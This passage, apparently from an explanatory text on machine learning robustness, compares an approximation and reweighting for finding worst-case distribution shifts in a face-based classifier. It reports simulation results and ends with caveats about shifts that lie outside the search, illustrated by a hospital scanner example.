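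Reweighting could estimate the loss under each shift instead, but large weights make the estimates noisy, and a search for the worst one tends to pick an estimate that is bad by chance. Thams and colleagues compared the two approaches on generated faces, where they could produce new images from any shifted distribution and measure the true accuracy. A network predicted gender from the images, and 31 numbers controlled how baldness, lipstick and other attributes depended on one another. These are averages over 100 simulations:

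| | Predicted accuracy after the shift | True accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Worst shift found by the approximation | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Worst shift found by reweighting | 82.1% | 88.9% |

The original accuracy was 91.2%. The approximation found the more harmful shift in 96% of the simulations and took 0.01 seconds instead of 2.14. In one typical case, the shift raised the share of bald people among older women from 4.7% to 10.9% and lowered it among young men from 37.8% to 21.4%. This shift was more harmful than any of 400 random shifts of the same size.

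These shifts are small compared with those in a sweep. The limit on the length of δ was 2. On balanced data with one shortcut, that would move q from 0.9 to only about 0.69, and reaching 0.1 would take a length of 6.2. With a limit of 8, average accuracy on the faces fell by 23 points. The approximation is least reliable for shifts this large, so a researcher should check any severe result on real examples of the groups involved.

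The search covers only recorded attributes and allowed changes. Thams and colleagues warn that a low worst-case loss can give false confidence if the real change is not among those allowed. At Mount Sinai, a search over age, sex and department would have treated the emergency department's inverted colours as fixed, so it would have missed the effect of a new scanner that stored images with the opposite colours.
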